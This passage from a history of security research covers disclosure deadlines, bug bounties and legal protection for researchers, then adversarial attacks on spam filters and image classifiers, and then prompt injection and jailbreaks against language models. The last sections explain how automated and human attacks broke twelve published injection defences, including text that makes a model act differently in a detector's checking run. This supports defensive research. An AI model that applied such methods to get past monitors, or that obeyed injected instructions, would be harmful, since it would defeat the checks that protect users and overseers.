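rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Nadia's attack works over the internet, reliably, without an account and without any help from the victim, so it gets the highest exploitability value, 3.9. It exposes confidential data but changes nothing, which gives an impact of 3.6 and a score of 7.5. If the attacker could also alter the router's data and shut it down, the impact would be 5.9 and the score 9.8. The basic score leaves out how likely anyone is to attack.

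The vendor releases a patch on 10 May, with an advisory that gives the CVE number and credits Nadia. She waits another 30 days so that owners can install the patch, then publishes the details on 9 June. If the vendor had missed the deadline, she would have published on 30 May anyway.

### From five days to ninety

*Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, by the hacker rain forest puppy (2000), was an early set of written rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. It gave a vendor five working days to answer a report and required updates at least every five working days after that. A vendor that kept in touch could take whatever time it reasonably needed to fix the flaw, but one that went quiet could expect publication. Rain forest puppy told vendors who wanted more than five days that, strictly speaking, they weren't entitled to any. Wysopal of the L0pht and Levy of Bugtraq helped with the first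 version of the policy.

In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey of Mitre tried to turn such customs into a standard. They submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. The draft gave vendors 7 days to acknowledge a report and asked them to try to fix the flaw within 30. The vendor could then ask the finder to withhold details for up to 30 more days while customers installed the patch. Finders were to allow extra time if the vendor was acting in good faith, and to go public with a coordinator's help if it wasn't. Christey and Wysopal warned, like Levy, that a patch can reveal the flaw even when the source code is secret.

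*Security Proposal in Jeopardy* (Fisher, 2002) reported that the two withdrew the draft a month later. The task force dealt with technical protocols, and the draft was a code of conduct for people. The International Organization for Standardization eventually took on the job with two standards, neither of which imposed a single deadline. ISO/IEC 30111 (2013) covered how vendors should investigate and fix reported flaws, and ISO/IEC 29147 (2014) covered how they should receive reports and publish advisories.

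Even finding the right person to tell about a flaw was awkward. In 2000 rain forest puppy advised finders who couldn't locate an address to write to five likely ones, such as "security-alert" and "support", whether or not they existed. *RFC 9116*, a technical standard published by the RFC Editor in 2022, defines a text file called security.txt that an organisation puts in a known place on its website to tell researchers how to report a flaw.

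Organisations that handled many reports set deadlines for the repair itself. Google (2015) listed deadlines of 45 days for CERT, 90 for Yahoo and 120 for the Zero Day Initiative, a company programme that buys vulnerabilities. CERT had once waited for a fix however long it took. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team to find serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline and enforced it strictly.

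This soon caused a row with Microsoft. According to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, Google refused to hold back details of one flaw until Microsoft's patch was ready, reportedly two days later. In February 2015 Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

In a 2020 trial, Project Zero published the details of each bug on day 90, regardless of when the vendor released a patch. It hoped that vendors would release patches sooner, giving users more time to install them. Vendors mostly didn't do so, and they kept complaining that details came out before users had patched. In 2021 the team therefore gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it. Willis (2021), writing for the team, admitted that defenders would wait longer for the details they needed to test patches and detect attacks.

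### Why a fixed date worked

According to Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. Of the 1,927 flaws the team counted under the deadline between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch.

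A vendor pays to write and test a patch, but its customers suffer most of the harm from a delay. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modeled this mathematically in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* and found that a vendor left to itself will usually patch later than would be best for society. Reporting a flaw privately does little to change that. With a deadline for public disclosure, the vendor knows in advance when further delay will bring it bad publicity and angry customers.

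The date also has to be hard to negotiate, or the vendor may put its effort into asking for more time. Project Zero applied the same rule to Google's own products and counted only ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases. The exceptions included Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that became public after 216 days. Vendors knew that more reports would come with the same deadline, so they had a reason to improve how they released all their patches instead of rushing one. One vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates, and another became 40 per cent faster at responding over seven years.

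Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, calculated that the average time to fix a reported flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 days in 2021, grouping flaws by the year they were reported. The samples were small, and the team was changing which products it examined. Schoen warns that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as urgent because the team is well known and will certainly publish. An unknown researcher reporting the same flaw might wait longer for a fix.

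Schoen also found that developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, took an average of 12 days to add a fix to the public source code and another 61 days to release it to users. During those two months, anyone who read the code could see what had been wrong.

One objection to this policy is that publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Project Zero replies that it rarely has to publish an unfixed flaw, and that its reports usually describe only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine. It argues that anyone skilled enough to find and exploit the others could probably manage without the report. This is plausible for the difficult flaws the team studies, though the team is assessing its own practice. The argument would be much weaker for a flaw that an unskilled attacker could exploit immediately.

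### Paying for bugs

In 2000 rain forest puppy told people who found flaws not to expect money, because asking for payment could look like extortion. The suggested rewards were public credit or perhaps a free software licence. Netscape had already started paying for flaws in its browser in 1995, but few companies followed. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) traces the spread of the bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported vulnerabilities, to well-publicised programmes at Google and Facebook in the early 2010s. Google's first programme, for the Chrome browser in 2010, paid $500 for a typical flaw. Microsoft did not offer bounties until 2013, when it promised up to $100,000 for new ways to bypass Windows' built-in defences.

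By then researchers could also sell flaws to brokers. Some brokers, such as the Zero Day Initiative, reported the flaws to vendors and used their early knowledge to protect their own customers. Others sold exploits to governments, which wanted the flaws left unfixed so they could use them for spying. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Bounties seldom matched such prices, but they appealed to people who wanted a flaw fixed or wanted credit for finding it.

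In 2016 the US Defense Department, which had once relied on small tiger teams, held a bounty called Hack the Pentagon. About 1,400 people registered, and the department accepted 138 of the vulnerabilities they reported. HackerOne, which ran the event, is one of several platforms that connect clients with independent researchers. These platforms check researchers' identities, pay them in different currencies and, if clients want, screen incoming reports.

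Critics say that platforms turn researchers into gig workers. A researcher may spend weeks looking for a flaw and earn nothing if there isn't one or if somebody else reports it first. A few people earn most of the money. Plantin and Hurel quote Katie Moussouris, who helped set up Microsoft's programme: "skilled bug bounty hunters rarely make a good living by Western standards".

They also cite research showing that the big platforms have taken control of rewards and publication timing. If a researcher accepts terms that let the client decide when to publish, the client can delay disclosure, as vendors did before deadlines.

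Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 people who managed bounty programmes for client companies. The managers' main complaint was "noise", meaning duplicates, flaws outside the programme's scope, and reports copied from an automatic scanner. They also had to find out which colleague was responsible for a faulty product and persuade that person to fix it. Most of them still enjoyed the work, but Plantin and Hurel found some of their interviewees through testimonials on the platforms' websites, so the sample may lean towards satisfied customers.

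### Threats and legal protection

Researchers who had permission to attack a system could still face legal threats when they published. In September 2000 a music-industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to break the digital watermarks it was considering as protection against copying. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that reported success and gave up any claim to the prize money so that it could publish. In April 2001 the Recording Industry Association of America warned that publication could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the team withdrew its paper from a conference. The researchers then asked a court to confirm their right to publish. The association said it had never meant to sue, and the team presented the paper in August. A judge dismissed the case that November without ruling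 on whether the law covered their work.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned people from bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, even if they copied nothing illegally. Software is copyrighted, so the ban could apply to a researcher who examined the program inside a car or an insulin pump. The act's exceptions for encryption research and security testing were narrow. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions every three years. In 2015 the Librarian approved one for good-faith security research on certain devices, including cars and many consumer products, and broadened it in later rounds.

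The other main risk was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" but did not define the phrase. It also let companies sue. Nadia could test a router she had bought, but looking for the same sort of flaw in a company's website would mean accessing somebody else's computer. A bounty programme can remove much of this risk by giving permission in advance and adding a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. Some AI companies have since offered safe harbours too.

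In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the computer-crime law for good-faith research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for a flaw or trying to correct one, avoid harming the public, and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy made prosecution less likely, but it is not a law, so a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't stop a state from prosecuting or a company from suing.

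### Does disclosure help?

All these rules assume that it is useful to find flaws and eventually publish them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence on vendors. It combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, and estimated that once a flaw became public, the chance of a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times its previous level. As an illustration, if a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of patching a flaw on any given day, it would take about 69 days for half of such flaws to be patched. With a daily chance of 2.5 per cent, it would take about 28 days.

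The study was observational, and flaws that people publish may differ from those they report privately. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data, plotted how long flaws in the group's data went without a patch, and the raw curves did not show the expected faster patching of published flaws. One possible reason is that finders keep the most serious flaws private and vendors fix those first. The statistical model is meant to adjust for such differences, so its result is more informative than the raw curves, but the result depends on having adjusted for the right ones. It also measures how fast vendors released patches, not how many users attackers harmed.

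Eric Rescorla made a more basic objection in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005). Finding and fixing a flaw prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found it, while announcing it helps attackers until users install the patch. If a program contains 5,000 flaws and researchers remove 50 a year, an attacker who needs only one is barely hindered. To check whether flaws were running out, Rescorla looked at how often people found vulnerabilities in a piece of software as it aged. The data could not rule out a constant rate, so there was no clear sign that this work was improving the software.

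Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) tested this with better records of when each flaw had entered the code. It followed OpenBSD, a free operating system, through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, and found that 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the first version studied. It analysed these separately, so that flaws introduced by new code would not hide a decline in the old ones. Reports of old flaws did become less frequent, though slowly, since half of them took at least 2.6 years to be found.

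OpenBSD was a favourable case because its developers regularly searched the code for security mistakes. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both products became more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better written. At least for software that people keep inspecting, this is good evidence against Rescorla's suspicion that the supply of flaws never shrinks. It doesn't settle whether the benefit of finding flaws outweighs the harm from attacks that follow their publication.

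That depends partly on rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. Two estimates of its rate, both from 2017, differ widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private stockpile and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws in a year. Trey Herr and colleagues estimated 15 to 20 per cent in *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), using records from vendors and an open-source library. One of their examples is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

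The two studies counted different things. The flaws in RAND's data came from people who wanted exploits that would keep working, so they had reason to keep flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and colleagues looked for flaws reported more than once in popular products such as Chrome and Android, where many researchers hunted for bounties at once, often with similar tools. Both studies missed anyone, including attackers, who found a flaw and kept it secret, because RAND counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public and Herr and colleagues relied on reports.

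The period also mattered, because RAND's data went back to 2002 and rediscovery seems to have become more common over time. Naked Security, a security company's news site, used the Herr data to report that Chrome's rediscovery rate rose from 2 per cent in 2009 to 19.1 per cent in 2016. Some of this increase may be due to more people looking for vulnerabilities, or to better records of duplicates.

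A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) noted a link with Rescorla's question. If researchers have found 100 flaws and each flaw has a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the program contains about 500. At 5 per cent it would contain about 2,000, and fixing 100 would make much less difference. These estimates are rough because some flaws are far easier to find than others.

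The higher estimate is more relevant to a vendor deciding how quickly to fix a browser flaw, since many people are searching the same code. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* suggests that companies use such rates to decide which patches to finish first. The RAND figure is a better guide for a government deciding whether to keep an obscure exploit. Both estimates describe a time when people did most of the searching. In November 2026, Project Zero, citing AI, announced that it would cut its deadline to 60 days in 2027 and 30 in 2028.

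## 2004–2021: Machine learning security before chatbots

While vendors and bug hunters were settling on disclosure rules for ordinary software, a smaller group of researchers began attacking programs that learn from examples. They started with spam filters, which spammers were already trying to evade for profit.

### Two innocent words

A simple spam filter learns a weight for each word by comparing how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total is above zero.

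Biggio (2025), in a talk called *Wild Patterns*, gives the example of a share tip that invites people to "start 2007 with a bang". A spam filter gives "start" a weight of +2 and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" +1 each, so the total is +6 and the filter blocks the message. The filter has also learned negative weights for "campus" (−4) and "university" (−3), which are signs of legitimate mail. If the spammer adds "campus" at the end, the total falls to +2, which is still too high. Adding "university" as well brings it to −1, and the filter lets the message through with the sales pitch unchanged.

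The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the research field to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for each change to a message. On a standard collection of e-mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed only 93.

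However, the spammer in that test didn't know the filter had changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the contest never settled. The spammer's favourite innocent words became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they became innocent again.

Dalvi's spammer also knew every weight in the original filter, which real spammers seldom do. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) described a spammer who learns about the filter by sending test messages. The spammer starts with a message that the filter accepts and changes it, one word at a time, into one that the filter blocks, stopping as soon as the filter's decision changes. This produces a message that is only just spam. The spammer then adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets it delivered must have a negative weight.

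In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tried this kind of attack on filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Adding thirty well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who couldn't send test messages needed up to 150 words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because spammers had already used many of them. Frequent retraining seemed to help the filter.

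### Evasion and poisoning

The spammer in these examples changes the messages but not the filter. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) separated such attacks from those that interfere with training. Researchers now usually call the first kind evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, and the second kind poisoning, in which the attacker alters the data the model learns from.

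A spammer could poison a filter by sending junk mail full of everyday words. As users marked these messages as spam, the filter would learn to treat those words as signs of spam and start blocking legitimate mail. In experiments on a filter called SpamBayes, an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make the filter unusable.

Barreno and colleagues also distinguished attackers by their aims. Some want to get something past the system without disrupting it, and others want to cause so many errors that the owner switches it off. The SpamBayes attack had the second aim, but poisoning can also serve the first. Biggio and Roli describe a poisoned image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign only when the stop sign has a particular mark on it.

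Like the cryptographers who followed Kerckhoffs, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the system uses. They were less sure that the attacker knows the training data, because an owner might be able to keep some of it secret.

### Attacking a neural network

An attacker can tell from the simple filter's weights which words to add. Many other models combine their inputs in more complex ways, and some researchers hoped that this would protect them. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files past it, but got half of them past a simpler version that only added up weights.

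Biggio and Roli recall suspecting that the attack suited only the simpler version. Biggio and others designed a new attack based on the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each part of the input would change the model's score. An attacker can follow the gradient step by step towards an input that the model gets wrong. The new attack worked on neural networks and other complicated models, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it to defeat detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

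Deep learning researchers found the same problem while trying to understand how neural networks represent images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such images adversarial examples.

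The altered images often fooled other networks too. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. When they altered digits to fool the first network and then enlarged the alterations somewhat, the second network misclassified 43 per cent of the altered digits. Random noise of the same size fooled it only 2.7 per cent of the time. An attacker could therefore use one model to develop altered images for attacking another.

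### One step within a budget

Most later papers limited the attacker to small changes. An image is a list *x* of pixel values between 0 and 1, and *f*(*x*) is the label that the model gives it. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

Here ε (epsilon) is the most the attacker may change each pixel. If it is 0.1, the attacker may make each pixel lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range. Some papers limit the overall size of the change instead.

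Szegedy's search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to make the change in one step:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ*J*)

*J* measures how wrong the model is about the image, and its gradient, ∇ₓ*J*, shows whether lightening each pixel would increase or reduce the error. The attacker lightens or darkens every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, choosing whichever increases the error.

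A hypothetical classifier might multiply each of four pixel values by a weight, add the results, and label the picture a cat if the total is above zero. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 would lower the total by darkening the pixels with positive weights and lightening the others.

| Pixel | Weight | Value before | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
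| 3 | +3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score | | +0.6 (cat) | −0.2 (not a cat) |

The score drops by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. Random noise would raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, so the changes would mostly cancel out. The drop also grows with the number of pixels. In a picture with 10,000 pixels and weights of the same average size, changing each pixel by only 0.0001 would lower the score by 2.

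Goodfellow and colleagues thought this also explained adversarial examples in neural networks, because networks behave roughly like simple weighted sums over short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less like weighted sums in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which makes the explanation doubtful. The attack still works. With a budget of 0.25, which left handwritten digits readable to people, one network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them and was on average 97.6 per cent confident in its wrong answers.

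Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the developer adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. This cut the error rate on such examples to 17.9 per cent. But they trained and tested the network on the same one-step attack, so the figure didn't measure how well the network would resist a stronger one.

### Why deep learning researchers missed the earlier work

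Neither Szegedy's paper nor Goodfellow's cites any of the research on spam filters. Biggio and Roli attribute this to different starting points, since the security researchers began with opponents who wanted to avoid detection, while Szegedy's group wanted to know what a network had learned. Another reason is probably that the older papers were mostly about simple models and text, and that deep learning was attracting many newcomers after its success in a 2012 image-recognition contest. An abstract for a talk at the University of Edinburgh makes a similar point about newcomers and adds that the insecurity of many new products is therefore unsurprising.

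Biggio and Roli have a stake in this, since Biggio's gradient attack came out at about the same time as Szegedy's paper and received much less attention. Still, their examples of rediscovery are convincing. One is the surrogate attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute for the target, finds inputs that fool the substitute, and tries them on the target. Biggio's group demonstrated it in 2013. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called distillation, and a year later Papernot's group showed that a surrogate attack could defeat it.

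They also object to searching for the smallest possible change. This is a good way to study how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop as soon as the model makes a mistake. An attacker would want the model to be as confidently wrong as possible within whatever limits apply.

### Thirty-two defences

Distillation was one of many defences that failed soon after publication. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and got past all ten. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading machine learning conference, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more.

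Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 study had the same weakness, which Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it gets stuck. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding, then testing the resulting image on the real system. If a defence relies on random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

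An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the specific defence. By 2020 researchers knew they were supposed to test their defences against such attacks. The designers of the thirteen defences Tramèr studied had generally done so, but not well enough. It is hard to attack one's own work effectively, partly because a designer whose defence seems to work has little incentive to keep trying to break it.

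The three studies don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the researchers chose which ones to examine. Two defences survived in 2018, and one of them was a version of adversarial training that used a stronger attack. This attack repeats the gradient step many times, moving the input back into the allowed range whenever a step takes it outside. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues still call adversarial training the simplest way to get a measurable improvement.

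### Rules for testing a defence

Like a failed tiger team attack in the 1970s, a failed attack on a classifier doesn't show that the target is secure. The attack may have had a bug. Biggio reports that his group later found mistakes in how widely used software libraries implemented one of the standard attacks.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a bad test, and in 2019 Carlini and others published a longer guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Their main rules were:

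- State the threat model precisely, including what the attacker knows and how large a change is allowed.
- Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and design an attack specifically for it.
- Check that the attack behaves sensibly. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and a bigger budget should never make the attack less successful.
- Publish the code and the trained model so that other people can attack them.

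A useful check is to remove the budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. The attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that still sometimes fails must be faulty. Biggio and Roli also recommend plotting the model's accuracy over a range of budgets, because the model that is most accurate on unaltered images may be the least accurate under a strong attack.

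Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving that no change within the budget alters the model's answer. But Biggio says such proofs are practical only in simple cases. As with the security kernels of the 1970s, a proof covers only the attacks that researchers included in the threat model.

### Would anyone attack this way?

An attacker who could make only small changes to an input became a standard assumption, much as the Dolev–Yao attacker had in protocol research. Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Papers often warned that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign to deceive a self-driving car, but a vandal could also knock the sign down or cover it up. Evtimov and colleagues summarise the paper as concluding that no realistic scenario requires the changes to be imperceptible.

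Evtimov and colleagues came to the same view after examining working products. Likely attackers usually couldn't make tiny changes to the pixels that reached the model, and would have no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes even if they could. Cruder methods were more likely and just as hard to stop. One group had fooled a driving system by projecting images of pedestrians and lane markings onto the road. Even a sound defence against small changes gives no guarantee against such projections.

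The standard attacker was also too powerful in some ways. Eykholt and colleagues criticise a 2023 paper in which a doctor or nurse evades software that looks for improper access to patients' records. The attacker has a copy of the detection model and, in the less demanding version, knows of roughly 24,700 accesses in a week, about 30 per cent of the total. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked seven days a week would know of about 140, from their own patients. Someone with enough access to get the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

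Eykholt and colleagues think these assumptions have held back defence. Attack papers can give the attacker unlimited access to a model, while reviewers expect defences to stop that attacker almost perfectly, without help from the rest of the system. In practice, a company could notice thousands of strange queries and block the account. Evtimov and colleagues found some support for detecting and blocking attackers this way, since even attackers who knew everything about the system seldom succeeded on their first try.

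Researchers still had reasonable grounds for starting with a simple problem. Biggio calls attacks with a fixed limit on changes to the input "toy problems", but says they at least have a clear mathematical form. Everyone can agree on whether an attack has succeeded, so one group can check another's claims. A defence that fails against small changes will also fail against any attacker who can make both those changes and larger ones.

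As a test, the budget let researchers show quickly and conclusively that dozens of published claims were wrong, but it was a poor guide to which systems were in danger. Biggio admits that progress has been small after more than twenty years, and attributes this to the difficulty of reliable testing. The slow progress weakens the idea that solving the toy problem would soon lead to solving the real one.

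Malicious software is a more realistic subject because its authors control the file that a detector examines. Their changes can be visible as long as the program still runs. In 2021 Biggio and colleagues inserted sections from harmless programs into malicious Windows files, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer added innocent words. The altered files got past research models and some commercial antivirus products.

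### Places to publish, and nobody to notify

Researchers working on these problems first met at workshops. After a one-off event at a machine learning conference in 2007, the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) began in 2008 alongside CCS, the computer security conference. It was still a specialist meeting when adversarial examples became popular. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on defences in about two years, and many of them went to the main machine learning conferences instead. Those conferences also accepted attack papers, and one gave Athalye and colleagues' study a best-paper award in 2018. The subject got its own full conference in 2023, when the IEEE held the first Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

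The researchers adopted the security conferences' respect for attacks but not their disclosure rules, and usually published an attack without notifying anyone first. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that solving spammers' problems for them might seem counterproductive, but argued that learning a classifier's vulnerabilities was the only way to fix them. They did not need to warn a vendor about Hotmail's filters, because Meek worked at Microsoft, which owned Hotmail.

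In most later papers, the researchers had no vendor to warn. They usually attacked a model they had trained themselves or a defence that somebody had proposed in print, and no customers depended on either. They also had no patch to wait for, because nobody knew how to remove adversarial examples from a model. Delaying publication would mostly have let other researchers keep building on defences that didn't work.

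This reasoning was weaker for attacks that also worked on products. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so a method developed on a laboratory model could help a criminal attack a commercial one. The antivirus attack affected real vendors and users, as attacks on chatbots would from 2022.

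## 2022–2026: Attacks on language models and defences against them

Chatbots gave researchers commercial products to attack, and anyone who could type could attack them too. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". According to David C, early reports treated it as a way of running commands on someone else's system, like many older flaws, but its cause turned out to be more fundamental.

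The earliest defences were very simple. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers added a line to the system prompt to switch off a feature such as web browsing. Attackers then added a line to switch it back on.

### Attacks by program and by hand

In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection against real applications built on language models. That year Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks. They looked for a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model begin its reply with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure", because a model that begins this way is likely to go on to comply.

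Their program used the gradient to suggest replacements for the tokens in the string. It tried 512 variations at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, for a string of only 20 tokens. Gradients had worked much better on images, because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such searches over text as close to random. The resulting strings were usually gibberish, and Biggio points out that this makes them easy to detect. His group has since developed an attack that swaps words for synonyms and keeps the request readable.

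People did better than these programs. They gave the model a character to play, tried the persuasion techniques that con artists use, or spread a request over a long conversation. VentureBeat reports that when the company Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at first and 78.5 per cent in conversations of several turns.

Agents made prompt injection more serious, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction can send e-mail, delete files or move money. In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank account, an office, a chat workspace and a travel service, with hidden instructions in some of the material the agent reads. The benchmark compares the final state of the simulated accounts with the expected one, so an attack on the bank account counts only if the money has moved.

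### Twelve more broken defences

By 2025 some defences stopped every attack on this benchmark. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes one that screens outside material before the agent uses it. With GPT-4.1 as the screener, the attack success rate fell from 54.53 to 0.00 per cent. But a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how the defence would perform against an attacker who had studied it first.

Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined this by attacking twelve published defences. Two members, Carlini and Tramèr, had helped to break the image-classifier defences described earlier. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed some text, scored how close it came to working, and used the most promising versions to propose more. In one type of attack, a language model rewrote the best attempts. In another, the researchers adjusted the weights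 of the model that wrote the attacks, so that it produced better attacks over time. The team chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat each defence, and also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defences by hand.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
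| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate detector to block suspicious text | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
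| | MELON | 95% |

The success rates originally reported for attacks on most of these defences were near zero. For MetaSecAlign, the rate was 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 96 per cent in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. They used different tests for different defences, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material to keep the model on the user's task. The successful attacks presented the malicious task as something the agent had to do first to fulfil that request, so repeating the request didn't help.

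MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. The automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without information about the defence. Once the attacking program had a description of MELON, it found text that made the model follow the injection in the first run but not in the summarising run, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

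So the cycle of published and broken defences has repeated. Nasr and colleagues think testing has become worse than it was in image research a decade ago, because many papers reuse old attack prompts. As with the earlier studies, though, their results can't give a failure rate for defences in general, because they chose the twelve defences they tested. They also allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. When attacking detectors, their program also received the detector's rating of how suspicious each attempt was, which a real attacker often couldn't get. People with much less information still produced 123 successful injections against detectors under the strictest conditions.

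Automated attacks are a weaker test of defences for language models than they were for image classifiers. A short program could fool an image classifier far more reliably than any person could, which gave researchers an easy standard test. On a set of language model tasks that both attempted, the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one of the human contestants succeeded every time. There were several hundred contestants against one program, so this doesn't show that a typical person is better. Nasr and colleagues compare this to ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target. Skilled people therefore need to attack a new defence before its success rate means much.

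### What the 2026 figures measure

Developers have made their models harder to attack. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time against Anthropic's Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rivals had rates as high as 92 per cent. The rate for Opus 4.5 rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred.

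If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the rates would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% after ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after a hundred

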